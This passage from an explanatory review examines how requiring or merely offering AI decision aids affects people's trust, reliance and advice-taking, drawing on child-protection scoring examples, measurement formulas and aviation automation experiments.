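# Required and optional use of AI decision aids: effects on trust, reliance and advice-taking

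## What it means to require an AI decision aid, and how trust and reliance are measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, score, warning or answer to use in a decision that the person still makes. Its users include loan officers, radiologists, airport screeners and the many office workers who now consult chatbots. Some organisations let individuals choose whether to use the aid, others show its output to everyone, and a growing number require people to use it as part of their job. Psychologists, economists and human-factors researchers study how these arrangements affect people's opinion of the aid, the influence of its advice and the quality of their decisions.

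Suppose a caseworker on a child-protection hotline must decide whether to send someone to visit a family, and the agency has software that turns the family's records into a risk score from 0 to 100. Under optional consultation, the caseworker sees the score only if they press a button. Under default display, the score appears automatically beside the case notes, but the caseworker can ignore it. Under required consultation, the caseworker must open the score before deciding but may decide against it. Under required following, the strictest arrangement, the caseworker must act on the score unless they get a supervisor's permission or write down a reason for departing from it.

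The word "mandatory" covers both of the last two arrangements, but an obligation to consult the score determines only what information the caseworker sees, while an obligation to follow it moves part of the decision to whoever built the score and chose its cut-off. If departing from the score requires a written reason that takes five minutes, agreeing is easier on a busy shift, so a rule that formally permits departure can discourage it in practice. A caseworker can also meet a duty to consult the score by opening it and closing it unread, which is token consultation. The formal rule also does not determine how free people feel (their perceived voluntariness), or whether a duty affects them through workload, responsibility, self-esteem or loss of control.

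Most laboratory studies of advice require participants to consult it, whether or not they call it required use. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, participants made a prediction about a person from a profile, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. Before giving a final answer, they had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read the advice, so nobody could skip it. Results from such designs describe people who have read the advice, but a caseworker who can choose whether to consult an aid may not read what it recommends.

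### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later work borrows this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, with items such as "The system is reliable". Reliance is a behaviour that occurs when the aid's output settles or changes the person's decision. Compliance means acting on the aid's advice or alarm, although in everyday English it also means obeying a workplace rule. A person who opens the aid because a rule requires it has met the requirement, but may or may not comply with the advice.

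Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the system. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, though often they do not. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The opposite case matters more when use is required. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

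Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, argue that trust can shape behaviour only where the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the system carries some risk. They had 88 people perform a flight task while a second system issued signals of varying reliability. Particular components of trust mediated the effect of the system's errors on behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. The experiment varied risk but did not take the choice away, so it did not test the part of the theory that bears on requirements. That part is plausible, and if it holds, a trust survey among staff who are required to follow a system's advice will predict little about what they do with it.

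Even when people are free to choose whether to use an aid, their trust in it is only weakly linked to their dependence on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. An agency that improves its risk score and sees trust rise should therefore expect use to change less than trust does.

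### Alarms and all-clears

Many aids give one of two outputs, an alarm or an "all clear". For these, Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished two responses, which researchers commonly measure as simple shares:

- compliance = alarms acted on ÷ alarms given
- reliance in the narrow sense = "all clear" signals accepted ÷ "all clear" signals given

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured both trust and reliance. Certified airport screeners and students searched X-ray images for guns and knives, half of each group with an aid that flagged suspect bags. The aid never missed a weapon, but about a quarter of its alarms were wrong. Professionals and students gave it similar trust ratings (4.3 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but the professionals followed it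 more often. They acted on 76% of alarms (compliance) and accepted 96% of all-clears (narrow reliance), compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Among the professionals, trust ratings had almost no correlation with either behaviour. Among the students, they correlated with compliance (0.56) but not with narrow reliance.

These correlations are rough because they rest on 12 professionals and 15 students. Fifteen professionals had the aid, but participants could turn its support off, and three did so for the whole session. The researchers left those three out of the behavioural analysis, so the 76% describes screeners who wanted at least some help.

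A raw share has another weakness, in that a screener who would have spotted the gun unaided still counts as complying with the alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), dealt with this by having participants do part of the task without the aid. From each person's hits and false alarms they computed a threshold, *c*, which is higher the more reluctant the person is to declare a target:

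*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Compliance is then the threshold without the aid minus the threshold after an alarm, and narrow reliance is the threshold after an all-clear minus the threshold without the aid. Zero means that the signal made no difference.

Sixty students took this test, looking for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red cue (digit present) or a green cue (digit absent). When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students did not use the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how the students responded to red ones. Chancey and colleagues, by contrast, found that false alarms changed only compliance and misses changed only reliance in the narrow sense, so it is still unclear how independent the two responses are.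 From here on, "reliance" has the broad sense of letting the aid's output settle or change a decision, unless the text says otherwise.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A high rate of reliance is desirable only if the advice is good. Over-reliance is accepting the aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis show that the number of cases counted as each depends on whether researchers know what the person thought before seeing the advice.

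Suppose the caseworker is about to dismiss a call that needs a visit, and the aid wrongly gives it a low score. The caseworker then dismisses the call. A measure that compares only the final decision with the advice counts this as over-reliance, even though the aid didn't change the decision. About half of the 22 experiments in the review measure reliance this way. A newer, equally common method looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. It measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

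The newer method requires a first answer, given before the person sees the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collect one. A caseworker whose screen opens with the score already displayed never records a first answer and may never form one. An agency that shows the score by default can therefore see how often staff agree with it, but cannot easily tell how often it changed their minds.

### Weight of advice

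Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a caseworker first puts a family's risk at 40, then sees a score of 70 and settles on 52, the weight of advice is (52 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

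*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, covering advice from people as well as algorithms. The average weight of advice was 0.39, below the 0.5 that would be sensible if adviser and advised were equally good and independent. The meta-analysis found no effect of whether advice was imposed or optional, but this is weak evidence because fewer than 5% of the pooled studies had looked at optional advice.

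The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, this ruled out 2.33% of answers. The measure can also take extreme values when the two are close. Someone who starts at 50, sees advice of 51 and ends at 53 gets a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in one analysis by dropping rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate, then setting remaining weights below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers typically score a move away from the advice as zero, the same as ignoring it, which pushes averages upward. The distortion is small in most experiments, but it could matter more where a rule provokes people into doing the opposite of what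 the aid recommends, because the usual scoring would hide that response.

An average weight can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from people who always move three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%. In their experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured pixels with a machine's recommendation, and averaging was the most common pattern. Earlier work with human advisers had found clusters of responses at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. This matters when consultation is required, because token consultation would produce a cluster at zero, but so would reading the advice carefully and rejecting it.

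### Volunteers and conscripts

People who choose to consult an aid differ from those who do not, and they consult it for some decisions more than others. These selection effects make it hard to compare optional with required use. Suppose, for example, that 40% of caseworkers consult an optional score and give it an average weight of 0.6 in their decisions. The other 60% never see it and so give it no weight, which makes its average weight across the office 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The agency then requires everyone to consult the score, and the average weight is 0.35. The weight per consultation has fallen from 0.6 to 0.35, even though the average across the office has risen from 0.24 to 0.35.

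The average weight could fall from 0.6 to 0.35 without anyone changing their opinion of the score. This would happen if the original volunteers still gave it a weight of 0.6 and the newcomers gave it about 0.18, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people resent the rule.

| | Optional | Required, volunteers unchanged | Required, volunteers cool towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight among the 40% who would volunteer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
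| Weight among the other 60% | 0 (never consult) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Average over all caseworkers | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two "required" columns have the same average but opposite implications for the agency. In one, the rule has brought in sceptics who use the score a little, while in the other it has also put off the people who used to value the score.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found this kind of selection when they gave 1,500 people a range of economic choices. Before each choice, they asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this task or save the conversation for a later one. Access to the chatbot was then random in nearly all cases. People wanted it more for complex tasks and for tasks with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. They rated the conversation as more useful when they had wanted it, and its effect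 on their choices was, if anything, larger. Looking only at conversations people had asked for might well lead to overestimating the chatbot's effects in general.

Whether people choose to use an AI also depends on what it would do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could pick an AI adviser or decline them all. They declined them all in 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft something, and 38% when it would act for them.

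Statistical correction can partly adjust for people who are offered AI help but don't use it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to AI help in a three-player bargaining game, and between 28% and 38% of them, depending on the form of help, never used it to make an offer. Access to an AI that could bargain on a player's behalf raised individual gains by 0.028 on a scale where 1 is the best attainable result. Dividing by the 64.6% who used it gives 0.043 per user. Neither figure was statistically significant, and the division assumes that access did nothing for non-users, which is doubtful because one player's better offers also benefit the others. More fundamentally, the 0.043 estimate applies to people who chose to use the help, while a requirement would change what the other 35% do.

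An agency could solve this problem by randomly assigning some offices to optional consultation and others to required consultation, then comparing all decisions in the two groups, including those of caseworkers who never opened the score. If it asked everyone beforehand whether they would consult the score, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their chatbot, it could also compare willing caseworkers across the two groups and so tell the two "required" columns apart. Comparing only the cases where someone opened the score would be misleading even with randomisation, because in the optional offices only willing caseworkers opened it. With the numbers above, that comparison would set 0.60 against 0.35, and the rule would seem to have weakened the score's influence. The comparison of all decisions, 0.24 against 0.35, shows that the rule increased it.

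## Why a requirement might change behaviour: workload, responsibility, self-esteem and control

Randomly assigning offices to a rule would show whether the rule gives a score more influence, but not why people had left the score unopened. This question also came up in an emergency room where the medical researchers Corey and Merenstein were testing a formula that predicts acute heart disease from seven facts about a patient. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports that physicians had to use the formula during one phase of the research, and that they used it on 2.8% of patients once it became optional.

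The formula had not changed. Perhaps gathering the seven facts took too long, or perhaps the physicians felt that a doctor should not need a formula. If a hospital made the formula compulsory again, the results would depend on which explanation was true.

### Workload

In a 1997 review whose terms later researchers adopted, Parasuraman and Riley define the use of automation as voluntarily switching it on or off. They call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Required use falls outside their definition of use, but they also describe "abuse", in which designers automate tasks and managers introduce the automation without regard for how well people will perform with it. They argue that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

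Disuse of a good aid may be the right choice, because operating an aid takes effort. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, reached this conclusion after an experiment in which five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing orders to four other aircraft. The autopilot was slower than a skilled pilot and burned more fuel, but it kept the helicopter moving while the pilot typed. The experimenters expected people to switch it on before typing and take back the controls afterwards, but none of the five did. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth regardless of whether they were typing.

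Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Kirlik modelled the task as a Markov decision process, a method for finding the policy with the highest average score when situations follow one another at random. Suppose the autopilot earns 1 point per second and the pilot's own flying earns 1.4, but only while the pilot is not typing. With 40 seconds between typing sessions of 10 seconds each, a pilot who never uses the autopilot earns 1.4 × 40 ÷ 50, or about 1.1 points per second. Switching the autopilot on for each typing session raises this to 1.3 if set-up takes one second, but lowers it if set-up takes more than seven. When delays to the typing were penalised very heavily, switching was worthwhile only if set-up took a second or less.

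A rule that made pilots engage a slow autopilot before every typing session would therefore lower their scores. Kirlik notes that the method applies to strategies an organisation mandates as well as to those people work out themselves. But Kirlik built the model after seeing the result and could not measure precisely how much delay hurt performance, so the model shows that the pilots' behaviour could have been sensible, but not that effort was their reason for it.

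Much of the effort of using a decision aid lies in reading and weighing its advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, describe this effort as a burden that recurs with every recommendation. An adviser also adds the decision of whether to consult, follow or disregard it. In their experiment on personal finance, an AI either advised on every decision or skipped some at random. Participants who considered themselves expert accepted less advice as the session went on, although the advice was always sound, and the decline was smaller when the AI skipped some decisions. Those who rated their expertise low tended to accept less advice when the AI skipped decisions. If the same happens at work, confident staff will be the first to accept less advice when they are required to read it on every case, however good it is.

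People may also follow advice because it saves effort. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes, and adopting a recommendation already on the screen takes less thought than working out the case. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, report an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs and saw an aid's verdict before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% where the aid was wrong and 13% where it was right. Some of those errors would have happened without the aid, but the pattern suggests the students accepted bad advice more often than they rejected good advice. On this account, few people open an optional aid that takes effort to read, but those who have to read it often follow it, even when it is wrong.

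Whether the extra influence improves decisions depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Mullin and Cohen (2013) used a simple probability analysis to show that, when people cannot, considering the advice and sometimes accepting it is worse than routinely accepting it or routinely ignoring it, whichever is better. For example, if an aid is right 80% of the time and a caseworker 70%, a caseworker who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin is right 75% of the time, whereas one who always accepts the advice is right 80% of the time. Required consultation puts staff in this position whenever they must judge the advice but have no way to do so.

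### Responsibility

A caseworker who dismisses a call on their own judgement has nobody else to blame if a child comes to harm, but one who followed a mandatory score can blame the score. Dzindolet and colleagues take the idea that people make less effort when they share responsibility from research on groups, and apply it to people working with machines. They expect effort to fall most when people feel dispensable, as they may when they think the aid is better than they are. A requirement could strengthen this effect by making the aid part of official procedure. When consulting the score is optional, a caseworker who chooses to open it remains more answerable for following it.

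People can also attract blame by going against an aid. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who pays an extra penalty for a mistake made against a recommendation. Their main example is a judge who hesitates to release a defendant with a high risk score, but the model fits the child-protection hotline equally well. Let an unnecessary visit cost 1 and a wrongly dismissed call cost 4. A caseworker who wants the lowest expected cost should dismiss a call only if the probability of harm is no higher than

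1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose the score recommends a visit, and the caseworker expects an inquiry, with a personal cost of 5, if they dismiss the call and harm follows. The cut-off falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

A caseworker who has taken the score into account and still puts the risk at 15% now orders the visit against their own judgement. Anything they had learned about the family that was missing from the software's data has no effect on the decision.

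A duty to give a written reason works differently because it burdens the caseworker even when the decision turns out well. If the form's burden in time and trouble is 0.5, the cut-off becomes (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 4), which is again 10%. If the burden is more than 1, the caseworker will send someone to a family they are certain is safe, because the visit is less of a burden to them than the form.

This pressure is usually uneven. Nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble, and an unneeded medical test seldom leads to a lawsuit. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect people to be more afraid of overruling a cautious recommendation than a bold one. In their model, decisions can be worse than they would be without the aid, but they can also improve if the staff's priorities already differed from the organisation's.

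Caseworkers who are afraid to overrule a score also have a reason not to open it when it is optional, since they cannot knowingly go against a recommendation they have not seen. Required consultation removes that option.

People may follow a recommendation too closely even when they don't fear blame. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If people compare outcomes with what would have happened if they had followed the advice, and losses count double, a mistake made against the advice counts twice as much as the same mistake made by following it. Promising not to punish people for departing from the advice would remove the fear of blame but not the loss aversion.

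### Self-esteem

Asking for help can feel like admitting that you need it. Sieck and Arkes give the example of auditors who see rating bonds as their professional duty and might feel they were neglecting it if they left the job to a simple equation. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, offer a way to separate such motives from mistakes. People may not recognise that they have a choice between the aid and their own efforts, or they may misjudge which is better. They may also know which is better and choose the other, which Beck and colleagues call an action error. Self-esteem is one possible explanation for such errors.

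Some of the students who searched for soldiers may have made this kind of error. In another version of the task, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen photographs, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

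The students' written reasons varied. In one experiment 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which suggests misjudgement. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, and one wrote that this seemed more "fair". This is closer to a feeling that rewards should be earned than to wounded pride. About 17% of students with an automated aid gave reasons of this sort, compared with 44% of those whose aid was another person, so the feeling may deter people less from consulting software than from consulting a colleague.

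Overconfidence is a rival explanation for all of this. Participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiments could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it, and greatly overrated their own accuracy. When feedback in the third experiment made participants less overconfident, they relied on the equation more and their judgements improved. If they had been protecting their self-esteem, correcting their confidence should have made little difference.

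A requirement could either protect or threaten self-esteem. If everyone has to open the score, opening it no longer suggests that someone needs help, so a caseworker who was embarrassed to ask for it may feel comfortable reading it. But if an agency imposes the rule only on certain people, perhaps after a run of errors, they may think the agency doubts their competence and reject the advice to prove otherwise. A rule for all staff should therefore increase the use of advice more than a rule that singles people out.

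### A worked example of effort and pride

Suppose a caseworker gains 1.0 by following the score on a particular case, but loses 0.6 through the effort of reading it and 0.7 in self-regard by yielding to it. The agency's software also lets people open the score and close it at once, for a loss of 0.1. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the caseworker does | Net benefit to the caseworker |
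|---|---|
| Leaves the score unopened | 0 |
| Opens it and closes it unread | −0.1 |
| Reads it and follows it | 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.3 |
| Reads it and ignores it | −0.6 |

If the choice is free, the caseworker doesn't open the score. If they have to read it, the 0.6 for reading applies whatever they decide, so they weigh only the benefit of 1.0 against the 0.7 loss of self-regard. The benefit is larger, so they follow the advice. If a token click satisfies the rule, they click and ignore the score, but the agency's usage log still records a consultation.

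In this example, a rule that people can satisfy with a click changes very little. Without the rule, caseworkers follow the score if the combined burden of reading it and yielding to it is below 1.0. The rule raises that threshold to 1.1, because following the score also saves them the click, which has a burden of 0.1. It therefore changes the behaviour only of caseworkers whose combined burden is between 1.0 and 1.1. The agency would do better to make evasion harder, for example with questions about the score. If a token consultation had a burden above 0.3, this caseworker would rather read the score and follow it.

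The rule may also change how much a caseworker loses by yielding. If it covers everyone and reduces that loss from 0.7 to 0.3, reading and following the score brings a net benefit of 0.1, so the caseworker does both even though a click would satisfy the rule. If the rule feels like an insult and the loss from yielding rises to 1.2, a caseworker who has to read the score ends up 0.8 worse off by following it and 0.6 worse off by ignoring it, so they reject it.

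With the original numbers, a caseworker who has to read the advice ends up at −0.3 instead of 0, so they are worse off by their own reckoning even though they now follow useful advice. A staff survey could therefore show dissatisfaction with a requirement that had improved decisions.

### Control

People may resist a requirement just because it is a requirement. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened, they feel driven to restore it. This drive, called reactance, is stronger when the freedom is more important or the threat is greater. People may respond by doing what a rule forbids, and they tend to find the forbidden option more attractive.

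Reactance depends on a freedom that people believed they had. Caseworkers who used to decide for themselves whether to open the score should therefore resent a new rule more than recruits who have always had it. An agency that starts with a voluntary trial and later makes the score compulsory may provoke more resistance than one that requires it from the start.

Requiring people to follow an AI's advice threatens their freedom more than requiring them only to consult it, but it also leaves them fewer ways to resist. When people only have to consult the AI, reactance (the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom) should lead them to reject its advice more often than if consultation were optional, even when the advice is good. Extending the rule to all staff might spare individuals embarrassment, but it would not reduce reactance much because it would restrict each person's freedom just as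 much.

People could also avoid an optional aid because they like being in control. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control. They base this partly on students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. Of these, 71% said they relied on themselves because the aid would not have earned them more. This is weak evidence, because the students had to choose between themselves and the aid, and they lost nothing by choosing themselves.

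### What people infer from a choice or a rule

People may also judge an aid by whether they chose to use it, reasoning, "I chose it, so it must be good." If so, choosing would itself raise trust, and people who chose to use an aid would rate it higher than equally willing people who had no choice. Simply comparing volunteers with people required to use the aid would not reveal this effect, because the volunteers may have been more willing to use it in the first place.

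A caseworker who is required to use a score may suppose that the agency tested it and found that it worked, or that a good tool would not have needed a rule. Someone who trusts the management is more likely to draw the favourable conclusion, so the same rule could raise trust in one office and lower it in another. Experience should gradually replace such guesses, but more slowly where staff rarely learn how their cases turned out. The emergency-room physicians had been required to use the formula, and whatever they had concluded about it, most did not think it worth using once they could choose.

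### Predictions

Several mechanisms predict the same change in behaviour, so a single rate of use cannot show which is at work.

| Mechanism | Optional consultation | Required consultation | Required following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | People skip even a useful aid if it takes too much effort | They follow more advice, good and bad, if they cannot avoid reading it; otherwise they click and ignore it | They follow without checking, because departing takes more work |
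| Responsibility | Some leave the score unopened so as not to have to overrule it | They depart from advice less often, especially cautious advice | They follow even advice they know to be wrong if departing costs enough |
| Self-esteem | People who see asking as an admission of need stay away | They use advice more if the rule covers everyone, and reject it more if the rule singles them out | They follow, with less embarrassment if the rule covers everyone and more resentment if it singles them out |
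| Control | Some prefer to rely on themselves | They reject more advice, especially if they used to have a choice | They think less of the aid and look for ways round the rule |
| "I chose it, so it must be good" | Choosing raises trust | Trust gets no such lift | Trust gets no such lift |
| "They force it on us" | No effect | Trust rises or falls with people's opinion of management | The same, perhaps more strongly |

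## Laboratory experiments with forced and voluntary automation

Researchers can test the control explanation by giving people a choice in one condition but not in another. Aviation researchers have done this for more than twenty years, mostly with automation that does part of a job instead of advising on it. Their practical question is when software should take a task from a busy pilot and when it should give it back. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a recent review, treats this as the field's lasting problem.

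A pilot who can turn automation on or off is much like a caseworker who can open a risk score or ignore it. When software takes over a task without the pilot's consent, the pilot has even less freedom than a caseworker who must follow the score, because the caseworker can still ask a supervisor for permission to depart from it. These experiments have no real equivalent of required consultation, though studies of chatbots come closer.

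### Army pilots with and without a choice

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* reports an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. The pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, had to put out warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, hold a drifting circle on a target and keep two fuel tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of the tasks. It scored about 85% on the circle task and 80% on the others, slightly better than a novice, so handing everything over was not always the best strategy.

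The software estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way. With voluntary handoff, a switch turned red when the estimate passed an upper limit, as a suggestion that the pilot hand over a particular task. It turned green when the estimate was low enough for the pilot to take one back. The pilot could ignore either colour. With forced handoff, the software took tasks and returned them by itself, and the pilot could not intervene. The researchers also varied the display. The "opaque" version showed only the switches, while the "transparent" version added a panel with the workload estimate, the limits and some control over how the software chose. Each pilot spent ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

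The simulator froze from time to time, and the pilots answered questions. On questions about comprehension, they averaged 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff, a large and statistically clear difference. However, the report's example of a comprehension question is which tasks the software had taken over in the previous round, and a pilot who worked the switches has an obvious advantage in answering it. Having the choice seems to have helped pilots know whether they or the software were doing each task, but they did better with forced handoff on questions about what was on the screen at that moment, such as the pattern of lights (0.64 against 0.56).

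The report's main claim about trust is that it depends on the handoff method. Vogl and colleagues tested this by combining a trust questionnaire with two behavioural measures, the share of time the software was doing a task and how much the pilots looked at the task during that time. They took less looking as a sign of more trust. Trust on the combined measure was higher with voluntary handoff (p = .002), but the separate measures give much weaker evidence of a difference. The table averages each separate measure over the two displays, and its p-values are corrected for the number of measures tested.

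| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: the system performs well (1–7) | 3.95 | 4.19 | .404 |
| Questionnaire: I understand the system (1–7) | 5.06 | 5.08 | .886 |
| Share of time on automation | 10% | 12% | .475 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 25.6% | 13.0% | .049 |
| Looking at the radio task while automated | 17.1% | 11.9% | .101 |
| Looking at the lights while automated | 6.2% | 2.8% | .153 |
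| Looking at the circle while automated | 11.6% | 10.1% | .638 |

When pilots could choose whether to use the software, neither their reported trust in it nor their use of it was reliably higher. Only the result for the fuel task was significant at the usual .05 level, and only just. A combined test can still give a strong result when several measures differ in the same direction, as all four gaze measures do. In the combination of measures that best distinguished the two conditions, looking at the fuel, light and radio tasks counted most and the questionnaire counted little, so the claim about trust rests mainly on where the pilots looked.

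Pilots may look at an automated task for reasons other than distrust. With forced handoff, they may have had to look at the fuel tanks to find out whether they were still responsible for them. With voluntary handoff, they could hand off whichever task they had no time to watch, so looking less may have led to the handoff rather than resulted from it. The software also scored well below perfect, so watching it was sensible. Vogl and colleagues say that voluntary handoff improved the "calibration" of trust, meaning how well trust matches a system's reliability. But reliability stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show whether pilots trusted the software more when it was more reliable.

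A sample of 24 is too small to rule out moderate effects, though it can reveal large ones. The difference of 0.24 on the first questionnaire measure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.7, calculated from the published figures. So having the choice could have raised stated trust by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, or lowered it slightly.

The pilots' ratings of their own workload were also similar, at 61.6 out of 100 with forced handoff and 60.8 with voluntary. The clearest difference in performance was on the radio task, where they scored 44 with forced handoff and 69 with voluntary. Vogl and colleagues think that forced handoffs disrupted coordination, which is plausible for a task that involves listening to a message and then acting on it. Part of the gain may have come from the software, if pilots with a choice handed it the radio task more often or at better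 moments.

Voluntary handoff also gave pilots a warning, because the switch changed colour before the handoff. Forced handoff removed both the choice and the warning. A third condition, in which the software announced a takeover a few seconds ahead and then carried it out, would have shown whether pilots missed the choice or the warning. Similarly, when staff object to a risk score that an agency imposed overnight, they may mind having to use it or not being told beforehand.

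The report recommends voluntary handoff with the opaque display, on the grounds that the transparent panel increased workload. But in its table of averages, multitasking efficiency, for which the report treats higher scores as better, was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. Pilots also scored higher with the panel on questions about what would happen next (0.63 against 0.29). Unless the table is wrong, the advice to hide the panel has little support. It also fits poorly with earlier research. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that a more transparent display usually makes people's use of automation more accurate, though it can also bias them towards agreeing with its advice.

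A desktop simulator also poses no physical danger. Chancey and colleagues found that trust affected behaviour only when relying on the system was highly risky. Pilots in a real helicopter might therefore resent a forced takeover more than these pilots did, or they might be grateful for one that prevented a crash. The simulator can still show how a handoff affects attention and coordination over a few minutes.

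### Automation that pilots start themselves

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a companion experiment at the same laboratory that compared two kinds of voluntary use. Seventeen Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes on a version of the same simulator. They could hand a task to the software whenever they liked, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold.

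Handing over a task unprompted predicted more time on automation than accepting a prompt did (coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193). Ranes and colleagues conclude that people use automation for longer when they start using it on their own initiative. The difference between the coefficients could be due to chance, since it is only roughly 1.75 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent. The pilots also chose how each episode began. A prompt came only after performance had slipped, when less of the five minutes remained and the pilot may have wanted only brief help. To separate the effect of initiative from that of timing, the researchers would have had to assign some pilots to prompts and others to starting the automation themselves.

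Neither the pilots' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this software after each trial predicted how much they used it. This fits the weak link between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found across many studies. The pilots used the software about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They handed the circle and the fuel tanks, which need constant attention, to the software more often than the lights and the radio. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Using automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with lower reported workload.

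A prompt that appears when performance slips is advice to get help, and busy pilots tended to follow it. An organisation that wants people to use an aid at difficult moments might therefore get some of that use by suggesting it at the right time, without requiring it. The experiment had no forced condition, so it cannot show how much more a requirement would have achieved.

### Suggestions and mandates

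In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis supervised by David Kaber, Clamann (2003) directly compared suggestions with mandates. Forty novices worked on an air traffic control task while also monitoring a gauge, and the computer used their performance on the gauge to judge when they were overloaded. In one trial it then suggested automating part of the air traffic task, and in another it imposed the change. A control group had no automation. The other participants each had one of four types, which gathered information, analysed it, made decisions or carried out actions.

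While the automation was running, participants did better on the air traffic task if the computer had suggested the automation than if it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation handled analysis or decisions, because responding to a suggestion adds to the mental load of demanding work, but found no sign of this.

The comparison covers only the periods when automation was running, so it may be affected by selection. If participants turned down suggestions that came at bad moments, the suggestion trial was left with periods that suited them, while the mandate trial included both good and bad moments.

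In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) gave students automation that switched on and off during an air traffic task. The students adapted better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions. The experiment did not vary who had the final say, but a risk score belongs with analysis and decisions, so forced handoffs of a radio or a fuel tank may be a poor guide to how people would cope with a compulsory score.

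### The burden of choosing

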